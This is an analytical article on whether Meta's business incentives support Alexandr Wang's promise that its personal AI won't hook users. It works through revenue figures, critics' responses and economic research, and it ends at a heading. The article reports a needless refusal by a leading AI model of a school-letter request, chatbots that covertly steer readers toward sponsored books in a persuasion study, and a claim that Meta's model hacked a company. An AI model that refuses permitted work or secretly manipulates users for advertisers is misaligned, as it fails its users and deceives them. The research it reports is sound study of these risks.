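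Meta says it does not show people ads based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The announcement does not extend that promise to posts and reels, which leaves open whether a conversation about insomnia, for example, could change what appears in someone's feed.

The policy has two other limits. Meta combines information only across accounts that a person has added to the same Accounts Center, its shared settings page, so if someone has kept WhatsApp out of theirs, their conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect their Instagram feed. The change also applies only in "most regions", which Meta did not list. In the announcement, Meta directs people to their ad preferences and feed controls, which adjust what they see, but mentions no setting that keeps AI conversations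 out of personalisation altogether. Meta later added an incognito mode to WhatsApp and the Meta AI app for conversations that, Zuckerberg said, "even Meta can't see". If that is true, Meta can't use those conversations for ads. Meta has made separate promises about data for Muse, its personal agent, which came later.

In New Delhi, Wang described an AI that knows a person's goals and interests, which are also what an advertiser would most like to know. Several of his examples would be valuable to a sales team, because someone planning an event needs a venue and someone who loves fishing or travel spends money on it. His example about diet, exercise and sleep is harder to classify. Health is on the list of excluded topics, but hiking is Meta's own example of an interest that leads to ads, so a request for a running plan could reasonably count as either health or an interest.

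Under the policy, an hour with the assistant can earn Meta money even if no ad appears during it, because the conversation can make ads in the feed more effective later. The policy doesn't show that Meta AI gives worse advice to benefit advertisers.

### If an assistant cut feed time by ten minutes

Keeping Wang's promise might cost Meta advertising revenue. Suppose, for example, that an assistant helps someone get on with their life, and their time in Meta's feeds falls from 60 minutes a day to 50. If ad load and the price per ad stay the same, Meta's advertising revenue from that person falls by a sixth.

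Meta's revenue per person was $16.56 in the last quarter of 2025, nearly all of it from ads, according to heise online's *Meta cashes in*. Dividing advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by the number of daily users gives a more recent figure of about $17.32, or 19 cents a day. A sixth of the quarterly figure is $2.89, or 96 cents a month. The worldwide average includes people who use only WhatsApp, which has few ads, so an American who scrolls for an hour a day probably brings in much more.

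Meta could replace the 96 cents a month in lost ad revenue per user with subscriptions or shopping fees. If one user in twenty subscribed, the subscription would have to cost about $19 a month. EconoTimes reports that the average purchase through Muse is above $200. A 1% fee, a rate chosen here only for the arithmetic, would bring in $2 on a $200 purchase, so about three such purchases per user every six months would replace the lost ad revenue. Either way, Meta would need more revenue to pay for the assistant's computing.

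If every user cut their feed time by a sixth, Meta would lose about $10.5 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, its apps earned only $1.1 billion from everything other than ads, mainly from subscriptions and businesses that pay to send WhatsApp messages. That income would have to grow more than tenfold to fill the gap. It grew 59% over the year, and at that rate it would take about five years.

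Better targeting could fill the gap sooner. To earn as much from 50 minutes as it used to earn from 60, Meta needs 20% more revenue per minute. The average price per ad rose 14% in the year to the third quarter, and another seventeen months at that rate would be enough. In the US and Canada, prices rose 20% in the year to the second quarter. So Meta could deliver what Wang promised and report steady revenue from the same people, provided prices kept rising and the loss of feed time did not make targeting worse. The shorter feed might also raise prices, since advertisers would be competing for fewer ad slots.

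Even with steady revenue, Meta would still have a reason to want the ten minutes back. Once prices are 20% higher, the lost minutes would have earned $3.46 a quarter instead of $2.89. Better targeting makes the loss easier to absorb, but it also increases the incentive to win back the time by making each feed minute more valuable.

This would change if Meta's income depended less on how long people spend on its apps. Zuckerberg told investors in July that he expected more of Meta's AI products to work like its ad system, in which businesses pay only when Meta gets results for them. An assistant that already knows someone needs boots by Saturday might make the sale with one suggestion, where a feed would need fifty ads. Meta would then have less reason to keep people looking at screens and more reason to get them to buy things.

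### What investors expect from the spending

Meta is spending heavily on AI. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion over the whole year. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so reaching even the low end would take about $49 billion more in the last three months. The midpoint of the range is about $38 for each daily user, more than half of what a user brings in from ads in a year.

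The spending has used up Meta's spare cash. Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Zuckerberg controls the company's votes, so shareholders can't overrule him, but to borrow this much, Meta needs investors to believe it will earn the money back.

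Investors have been asking when Meta's spending on AI will pay off. Gerut quotes Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who wrote that they still wanted clarity on how the company's capital spending would turn into returns. Otto put analysts' average forecast for that spending in 2026 at about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 total. On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of Meta's new AI products would be the first to show a material return. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic about all of them and did not pick one. That quarter, Morningstar's *Meta earnings* reported that higher sales from AI had failed to impress investors, as profit margins had fallen to 31% from 43% a year earlier.

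For now, most of the return Meta can point to on its AI spending comes from the feeds and their ads. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* noted in 2025 that management credited AI with improving both engagement and the money Meta made from it, and Meta gave the same explanation in October 2026. By AlphaSense's account, management said its new AI businesses could begin to contribute revenue in 2027. Investors would presumably value a dollar from a subscription as much as a dollar from an ad, so their demands don't require Meta to keep people scrolling. But until the new income arrives, Meta has to use income from the feeds to justify much of the cost of its AI, which Wang said would free people from staring at those feeds.

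Meta can also use the same computers for either personal agents or its feeds. In July, Li explained why Meta was confident it could use everything it was building. She said that extra capacity had proved "extremely valuable in scaling experiences like Reels" in the past, and that she expected the same again. If personal agents earn less than Meta hopes, it can use the spare capacity to make the feeds more engaging.

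## How did critics and commentators receive the claim?

Hardly anyone answered Wang directly, and news outlets mostly reported his remark about screens without quoting a critic. The wider idea of personal superintelligence drew plenty of criticism, but critics were responding to Zuckerberg's short letter of July 2025 and his much longer essay of August 2026.

### Responses to the speech

Benzinga led its report with the remark. It described Wang as pushing back against concerns about screen addiction, reported his line about incentives and ended with how Meta's shares ranked. In India, Business Today presented the speech as an ambitious vision of AI as a digital partner in daily life, and FinTech BizNews covered it alongside keynotes from the heads of Philips, Kyndryl and Schneider Electric. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a round-up of leaders'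 remarks at the event, highlighted Wang's promise that the AI would do more than handle a person's admin.

Observer went further by connecting the remark to the Los Angeles trial, but it quoted nobody who disputed Wang's answer and closed with his words about losing customers and public trust.

Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, published by the AI Now Institute, objected that speakers at the summit were using the language of public interest, such as "AI for Good" and "democratization", to justify a future of exclusion and environmental damage. They were criticising the vocabulary of the whole event, not replying to Wang.

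Wang's answer was short, and Zuckerberg's testimony the day before was a bigger story about the same worry, so the lack of a rebuttal doesn't mean that people believed Wang.

### What the critics were answering

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 was 616 words long. He returned to the subject a year later in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised on 28 July. On 10 August, Meta published his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which runs to about 6,500 words.

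In the essay, Zuckerberg argued that the greatest danger is a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence, and that the remedy is to give it to everyone. He promised each person an agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances and hobbies. He did not discuss screen time. He came closest when he wrote that the agent would "free up time for the things you enjoy" and that glasses would keep people "present in the moment" with those they care about. PPC Land (2026) counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram".

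Much of the criticism in August concerned other dangers. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control a superintelligence when its existing model had just hacked another company. A year earlier, Futurism had quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who argued that business owners given a personal superintelligence would use it to automate other people's jobs. Both objections are serious, but they have little to do with whether Meta's assistant would leave people hooked.

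### Meta's record on privacy and attention

Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, came closest to the worry that Wang described six months later. Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, began with Meta's data on the behaviour of billions of people, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack. In his view, Meta is very good at working out what keeps people clicking and giving them a lot of it. He thought the company liked to judge its work by asking "did aggregate time on site increase, y/n?" He expected Zuckerberg to use AI to keep people clicking too.

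The emails and performance review in the Los Angeles trial later supported much of Karpf's description of the feeds. When he extends that description to the assistant, he is making a prediction. He assumes that a company will keep doing what made it rich, which is reasonable but not certain.

Nick Heer looked instead at Zuckerberg's earlier promises. In Pixel Envy's *The Vagueness and Vagaries of ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, written in August 2025, he went back to the "privacy-focused vision" that Zuckerberg published in 2019. Zuckerberg had said Meta should encrypt messages across all its products, let people delete old posts automatically and make its apps work with those of other companies. Six years later, Heer found that Messenger encrypted messages by default but Instagram did not, that neither Facebook nor Instagram had automatic deletion, and that the apps remained largely closed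 to outsiders. He also noticed that Zuckerberg tended to find new principles when they suited the company, apologizing for harmful content in one year and complaining about too much moderation in another.

Others made similar comparisons after the August essay. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, recalled that Zuckerberg had also sold Facebook as a way to empower ordinary people. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of Meta, thought it no coincidence that a new utopia had arrived just as the old one was "in tatters". Chris Tozzi, in TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*, brought up a 2020 campaign in which Meta said it was standing up to Apple on behalf of small businesses. Apple had just restricted the tracking that Meta's ads relied on.

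Zuckerberg responded on privacy by promising that Meta would build a "fully private mode" for its agents, in which it could neither read a person's information nor let anyone else see it. He compared this to WhatsApp's encryption, which helps his case because that encryption already exists and billions of people use it. Heer also gave Meta credit for encrypting Messenger by default in 2023. Meta AI's incognito mode already offered something similar, although Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's policies otherwise let it use nearly every interaction with Meta AI to train its systems.

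But an agent is harder to keep private than a message, because it has to book the table, pay for it and tell the restaurant who is coming. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly, who advises businesses on using AI, listed what encryption leaves open, including records of what the agent did, the permissions it holds, backups, advertising profiles and whatever it sends to other companies. He pointed out that Zuckerberg had given no technical design or delivery date. He also noted that Meta had agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier privacy order.

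The private mode would not address the concern about attention. Someone could still be awake at two in the morning having conversations that Meta cannot read. Zuckerberg did not answer this half of the objection separately. His closest answer is the argument he shares with Wang, that people will refuse an agent that works against their interests. Heer had doubted that Meta needs people's trust, because they had kept using its apps even after it wore down their expectations of privacy.

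### Intimate data and dependence

A feed learns about people from what they watch, but a personal agent would also know about their calendar, bank balance and family arguments. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* called such an agent "a formidable data-harvesting and dependency engine". It argued that this follows from the design, because the agent can help with people's health, money and relationships only if it knows about them, and people rely on it more as it learns more. Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, asked who would pay for the free version, and gave the old answer that people who pay nothing are themselves the product.

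The private mode would help with the harm of collecting data, but not with the separate harm of creating dependence. Dependence also differs from compulsive use. Many people depend on their calendar, for example, and have no wish to give it up.

Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, explained in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) why dependence might matter even to a contented user. He uses the term "AI individualism" for a shift from networks of people towards AI tailored to one person. Someone who needed advice about a boiler might once have asked a neighbour, and later helped the neighbour with something else. A chatbot gives the advice at any hour and the user owes nothing in return, so the neighbours have one less reason to talk. Brandtzaeg feared that many small losses of this kind would weaken the ties that make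 up a society.

Wang said personal superintelligence was about "deepening your relationships". If Brandtzaeg is right, an assistant could fail at that without hooking anyone, and its users might not notice. Brandtzaeg cited research that links heavier chatbot use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. But the causation could also run the other way, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Brandtzaeg also accepted that an always-available assistant could be a lifeline for people who are isolated or overworked.

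In *Mark Zuckerberg doesn’t understand how to live*, Elizabeth Lopatto (2026) wrote that using an agent for relationships and hobbies misses the point of having them. Zuckerberg had written that his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake each weekend, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions as they bake. Lopatto replied that choosing the recipe is part of the attention a parent gives a child, and that he might have picked a bad one and had a good story to tell, or picked one of his grandmother's and talked about her. She made the same point about knitting, which people do because they enjoy it, not because they need scarves. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* added that Zuckerberg had not considered that some people may not want an agent working on their hobbies.

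The baking example also supports Zuckerberg's case. The agent does the shopping, and he and his daughter spend the time baking together rather than staring passively at a screen. A parent who would rather choose the recipe still can. Most of Wang's own examples are similar, such as the AI contacting venues while the person goes fishing. So Lopatto's objection is strongest when the agent takes over something worth doing for its own sake, and weak when it takes over a chore. People will disagree about which tasks are chores, which lends some support to Zuckerberg's view that they should decide for themselves.

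### Vagueness

Critics of the 2025 letter complained mainly that it said very little. Karpf thought "superintelligence" was just a new name for artificial general intelligence, the older term for AI that can match people in every area. Siegler went through the letter almost line by line in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'* and read the word "personal" as branding, a way for Meta to claim a term its rivals were already using. Heer wrote at Pixel Envy that the language was loose enough to cover whatever Meta did next, whether that was a new kind of assistant or animated stickers in chats.

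Commentators who found a concrete plan in the letter often thought it was too small. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, wrote that it sounded as if Zuckerberg just wanted people to make better Reels, and contrasted this with rivals' talk of unlocking the secrets of the universe. Vox's *Mark Zuckerberg’s unbelievably bleak AI vision* (2025) recalled Steve Jobs asking a Pepsi executive whether he wanted to sell sugared water for the rest of his life, and concluded that Zuckerberg did. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* doubted that Zuckerberg believed in superintelligence as others define it.

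A year later the essay was ten times as long, but Daly still found no definition of superintelligence in it. He argued that this helps Meta, because any feature it ships can count as progress and anything its models can't do can wait for a later version. As he put it, "There's no test the claim could fail". He also said that a sleep monitor and a recipe planner are ordinary product features, and compared presenting them as signs of superintelligence to presenting cruise control as a sign that teleportation is nearly ready.

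Zuckerberg had become more specific about some things by then. He described free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. He said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing its models. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that people can download and run on a personal computer. Critics could check the release immediately and the rest eventually.

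The complaint that the vision is vague is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is small. If Zuckerberg mainly means an assistant in glasses that helps with errands and exercise, the plan may be dull, but people can picture it and later compare it with the product. Daly's criticism applies better to the word "superintelligence" than to "personal". Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang said what Meta would count as evidence that someone's life had become more active, and this narrower vagueness is what matters to whether Meta's AI will leave people hooked.

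### Advertising and the cost of the data centres

Several critics suspected that personal superintelligence was a story for investors. Siegler noted that the 2025 letter appeared on the day of an earnings call, when Meta had to defend its AI spending after Llama had disappointed. He added that researchers were turning down enormous offers, partly because working for a company that depends on advertising did not inspire them. A grander mission might help with both problems. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* also suggested that the timing was no coincidence. Three weeks later, Fortune reported analysts' view that investors still wanted better products that increase engagement and sell more ads, as Meta had always promised, and saw superintelligence only as a means to that.

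Daly developed this into an argument about Meta's spending. He wrote that Meta's AI business is mostly a better machine for targeting ads and keeping people engaged. He called that a fine business but did not think it could justify Meta's planned investment for 2026. An agent for every person on Earth, he argued, is a market big enough to justify almost any amount. Daly compared the essay with Zuckerberg's campaign for the metaverse, the immersive virtual world that Zuckerberg renamed the company after. Meta's metaverse division has lost more than $80 billion.

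A somewhat different suspicion is that the agent will itself become an advertising product. The Next Web reported that sceptics saw "fresh branding for the same engagement-and-ads machine". Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, warned in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that advertisers could pay to have an ad-supported assistant steer its user towards what they sell. He didn't think charging a monthly fee to remove the ads was much better. His worry is more about bad advice than lost hours, since an assistant could steer someone to the wrong product in seconds.

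None of this shows that the product would fail to help people. The timing of the letter may explain why Zuckerberg published it that day, but it is little evidence of what Meta will build. Newton called the August essay "self-serving" and matched its policy proposals to Meta's commercial interests one by one, but also said that any technology chief executive would do the same. The spending is also consistent with Zuckerberg's account, since giving billions of people an agent that works day and night would take a vast amount of computing power.

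The auction is a more substantial reply, although Zuckerberg did not present it as one. People who want more from their agent would bid for computing power, and he said the auction would get them the lowest possible price. Meta would then earn money from the work an agent does, whether or not anyone is looking at a screen, so it would have less need to sell attention. But most people would presumably use Zuckerberg's free version, and he did not explain how Meta would pay for it. Daly and Brandtzaeg objected that auctions favour people with more money, which is true, and the free version only partly answers that objection.

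### The case in favour

Some readers welcomed the essay. *Zuckerberg’s manifesto on AI revives the spirit of Philadelphia* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, called it a "sensational coup". It traced the essay's main idea to Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison, who wrote together as Publius to argue for an American constitution that would keep any one power from dominating the rest. The Week's opinion round-up, *Meta*, quoted Adam Thierer of *National Review*, who found Zuckerberg's optimism refreshing after the gloom from academics and other AI executives. Thierer preferred to allow experiments and deal with problems as they arise.

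The argument they praised starts from the fact that people want different things. Zuckerberg wrote that no single superintelligence could serve everyone, because it would have to rank some people's values above others'. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. As an example of what he wants to avoid, he described a leading AI model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Many people who distrust Meta would still find that refusal irritating.

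Even some critics supported wide access. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* said the aspiration deserved support, and Brandtzaeg agreed that a single, centralised superintelligence would be dangerous. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best ...", but told Chan and Ortutay that he was right about the importance of open-source AI.

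The focus on personal aims is also the part of the case that helps Wang most. An agent that truly follows its owner's goals would have to help an owner who wants to spend less time with it. If someone asked an agent aligned in Zuckerberg's sense to keep them off Instagram after ten at night, it would do so, even though Meta would lose the ad revenue. A recommender system that learns only from clicks has no comparable way to account for such a wish.

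Critics also questioned whether people would control the agent. Serious Insights objected that "access is not power", because an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. Daly compared the plan to handing everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer. Meta would still own the machines, write the rules and ship the updates. Muse Glimmer partly addresses this objection, since a person who runs a model at home doesn't need Meta's computers and can keep the version they like. But most people won't do that, and Zuckerberg was offering them an agent that Meta runs.

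Zuckerberg wrote that once billions of people were using and scrutinising personal agents, Meta and others would "have solved alignment to individuals' interests", because people would not have adopted agents they couldn't trust. Daly thought this was circular. He wrote that "adoption only proves adoption" and pointed out that "billions of people used Facebook".

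## Do Meta's incentives support the promise, as Wang argued?

Meta's incentives support only part of what Wang promised. Competition gives Meta a good reason to build an assistant that finishes the jobs people give it, because users can see whether it did. It gives Meta much less reason to build one that is easy to stop using, or one whose advice has no commercial slant, because users often don't notice when it falls short in these ways, or keep using it anyway.

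### The argument step by step

Wang made his incentive argument in a few sentences and left some of it unsaid. In full, it goes like this:

1. A personal AI knows its user so intimately that people will only use one they trust.
2. People can tell whether their AI is serving them.
3. If it isn't, they can leave.
4. Rivals offer something better.
5. So Meta has to serve its users or lose them.

Wang said that people need to trust a personal AI and that the field is competitive. His argument depends mostly on two assumptions he didn't state, that people can tell when an AI fails them and that they can leave. If people can't tell a good assistant from a bad one, competition doesn't reward the good one.

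The point about trust is weaker than it sounds, because people can trust a company that doesn't deserve it. They also hand over personal data while saying they worry about privacy, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) finds that whether users of AI assistants know a platform's policy on training its models with their data explains this gap better than indifference does. If so, people's need for trust restrains Meta only to the extent that they know what Meta does.

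### Why use doesn't prove benefit

Wang said people won't use an AI that doesn't help them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use is a reason to doubt this. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how people can use a product more while it makes them worse off, even if the company means well.

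They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, two systems make a person's decisions. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but system 1 reacts first after each post or video. If the item appealed to system 1, the person goes straight on to the next one. System 2 decides whether to continue only when system 1 has no interest.

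Four numbers describe a session. Each item is worth *v* to system 2 while it still wants to be there, and the time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that system 2 wants another. There is also a probability *p* that system 1 carries on regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average, this gives:

items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

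net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time the person wants to be there, and the second covers the time after they would rather have left. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and only the moreishness changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items seen | Items seen after wanting to stop | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
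| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions become almost three times as long and the person loses nine-tenths of the benefit. They still open the app because a visit has a net value of 1, which is more than they would get by staying away. At *p* = 0.92, a visit would leave them worse off, so they quit.

So Wang is right that people abandon a product that does them no good. But in this example, the threat of losing users only stops Meta from making the product worse than nothing. Anyone tracking session length would see steady improvement until the user left. Meta would move back towards a value of 10 only if a rival offered the user more than 1.

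Use can also grow without any moreishness. If *p* is 0, *v* falls to 1.8 and *q* rises to 0.9, the person sees ten items instead of five and gets a value of 8 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes ten messages to plan a trip it could have planned in five would have the same fault, and its measured engagement would be twice as high.

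The model is theoretical and was designed with streams of posts and videos in mind. It also shows that use is a good guide to benefit when nothing on offer leaves people wanting much more and everything is worth about the same. An assistant that only runs errands might come close to meeting the first condition, but one that ends each answer with another tempting suggestion would not.

### When competition makes products more addictive

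Wang treated the number of rivals as a safeguard. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, built a model in which more competition sometimes makes services worse. The platforms are free, earn more when people give them more attention, and choose how addictive to be. In the model, making a service more addictive, for example through infinite scrolling or intrusive notifications, makes it less worth joining but makes each extra minute more tempting once someone has joined. People see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join, and then divide a limited amount of attention among them.

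Competition pushes platforms to be less addictive, because someone who has alternatives can more easily refuse to join a bad one. But it also pushes addictiveness up, since each platform can take users' time from the others by being more addictive.

The outcome depends largely on how scarce attention is. Suppose someone has so little free time that they would spend all of it even on a harmless service. A monopolist then gains nothing by making its service addictive, since there are no more minutes to get. Two rivals can gain, because each can take minutes from the other. Both make their services more addictive but still split the time evenly, and the user is worse off. If attention is plentiful, a monopolist raises addictiveness until the person is barely willing to stay, and competition from a rival can limit this.

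I calculated these figures, in arbitrary units, from the formulas in Ichihashi and Kim's illustration. When a person has 0.6 units of attention, a monopolist chooses zero addictiveness and the person's net benefit is 0.15. With two rivals, each chooses 0.07 and the net benefit falls to 0.11. When the person has 1.2 units of attention, a monopolist chooses 0.31 and the person gets no net benefit, while two rivals choose 0.21 each and the person gets a net benefit of 0.05.

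Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the attention people have, because more platforms compete for the same hours. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competing platforms also make their services more addictive than they would if they acted together, however much attention people have. The platforms would then earn more by agreeing on a limit.

Wang told his audience that everyone leads a busy life. If that means people have little attention to spare, Ichihashi and Kim would expect competition to do harm.

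Their model describes feeds better than it describes an assistant that does jobs, though. Remembering a food allergy makes an assistant more useful and also leads people to use it more, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition over features like that improves quality. The harmful result also requires people to use several platforms at once. If people could join only one, they would choose the least addictive, and competition would drive addictiveness to zero. Wang's talk of people "hiring" Meta for the job suggests choosing one assistant, but so far people use several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 82.4% of 170 active users used two or more.

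How platforms earn revenue matters even more. When the platforms in the model charge a fixed price instead of earning from attention, none of them makes its product addictive. But people aren't always better off, because they have to pay. If their total attention is fixed and there are at least two platforms, they do better with free, somewhat addictive ones.

Ichihashi and Kim also apply the model to personal data, a version that more closely resembles a personal AI. A service that collects a lot of data is less attractive to join because users lose privacy. But the data lets the service tailor itself to each user, who then has more reason to spend time there. An AI that "knows you" could have the same two effects.

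### Staying because everyone else does

People may also keep using a product they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, first for TikTok and then for Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

The economists began by asking how much money each student would want for deactivating their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Someone who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have accepted. Users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram, which suggests that they valued both.

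Next, the economists described a plan to ask all participating students at the same university to deactivate their accounts, which they would carry out if they recruited two-thirds of the students there. Users wanted less money to leave if the others were asked too, $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, because a platform is worth less when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all the participants, including themselves, deactivate together. This time the average user was willing to pay $24 to switch off TikTok and $6 to switch off Instagram. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something. Their use of the apps, or their answers to the first question alone, would have suggested that most of these students were satisfied customers.

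In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that among users who wished their platform were gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok stayed mainly because they feared missing out.

The result for Instagram, which Meta owns, is the weaker of the two, since $6 is a small sum and fewer than half of its users would have paid. The sample was also limited to students willing to consider deactivating, and only 46% of those who began the Instagram survey went on to that part. But students who thought the mass deactivation more likely to happen valued Instagram's existence even less, so the averages may understate the trap.

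Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps and found no trap, as users still valued the apps when asked about switching them off for everyone. This gives Wang some support, because an assistant that plans someone's exercise or books a hall is more like a map than like Instagram. People without one aren't left out when their neighbours have one.

It might not stay true, however. Zuckerberg's example about superintelligent lawyers implies that people without an agent do worse as others get one, and may feel forced to adopt one themselves. If friends' agents began arranging dinners with each other on WhatsApp, people without agents could miss the invitation. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't have its product, and that splitting a market among more platforms wouldn't necessarily help.

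### What an assistant's memory does to the cost of leaving

Even without social pressure, a person who moves to a rival assistant loses time, data or convenience. This loss is called a switching cost. It weakens competition because a company can treat its existing customers a little worse before leaving becomes worthwhile for them.

Memory could make a personal AI unusually hard to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that someone who leaves an assistant after years has to teach a new one their preferences from scratch. If the old one also knew about their troubles and how they coped, leaving is emotionally hard too. The better Meta's AI knows a person, the more that person would lose by leaving it. So an assistant could earn its users' loyalty with good service, then keep them with worse service once they depend on it.

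This argument is conceptual, and some recent evidence goes against it. In March 2026 Anthropic added a tool that lets people bring memories from ChatGPT or Gemini to its assistant, Claude, in less than a minute, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. Later that month Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced a similar tool for Gemini. Rivals have an obvious reason to build these tools, since every import wins them a customer, and this is the kind of competition Wang had in mind. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) goes further by treating the remaining obstacles as temporary engineering problems, although it accepts that downloading and processing the data may for now take more effort than most people are willing to make.

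But people can move their data only if the company they are leaving lets them export it. To move a full chat history to Gemini, a person must first download it from the other service, which can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Transferring an assistant's memories also doesn't transfer its access to a calendar, a bank account or a group chat, which the person has to grant again. Meta's rivals can't copy its control of WhatsApp and Instagram.

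*Beyond Benchmarks* takes the widespread use of several assistants as a sign that switching between them is easy. That is probably right today, when many people use assistants for separate questions. Switching may be harder once an agent has run someone's household for three years. Someone can also have an account with a second assistant without relying on it.

Wang promised an AI that helps people pursue their goals, but memory can also make an assistant worse at this when those goals change. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes what happens when an assistant's stored picture of a user outweighs the user's current request. Someone who has asked for restaurant tips every Friday for a year may keep getting them after deciding to save money.

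### Noticing slanted advice

People can't punish a company for something they don't notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

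Of the people who used the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced it only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

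Fewer than one in four people who faced open persuasion reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% reported noticing bias.

At the end, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. Chatbot users were also happier with the experience than people who had searched. When the researchers revealed what they had done, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

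The steering seems to have done these readers little harm, but the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. A real advertiser may pay to promote something that is worse or costs more. And if people are just as satisfied after being steered, dissatisfaction won't send them to a competitor, so the company has less commercial reason to stop. The experiments show what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to sell, but they are not evidence that Meta's assistant does this.

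Assistants are also hard to compare. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI products gave to shopping questions, and found that the recommended products often changed when someone asked the same question again. A person who gets an odd suggestion can't easily tell whether it came from an advertiser or from chance.

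Moving to a rival may not solve the problem either. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google has put ads in its AI Overviews and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also found that a short request for a comparison table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but people have to suspect a slant before they think of asking.

### The best case for Wang

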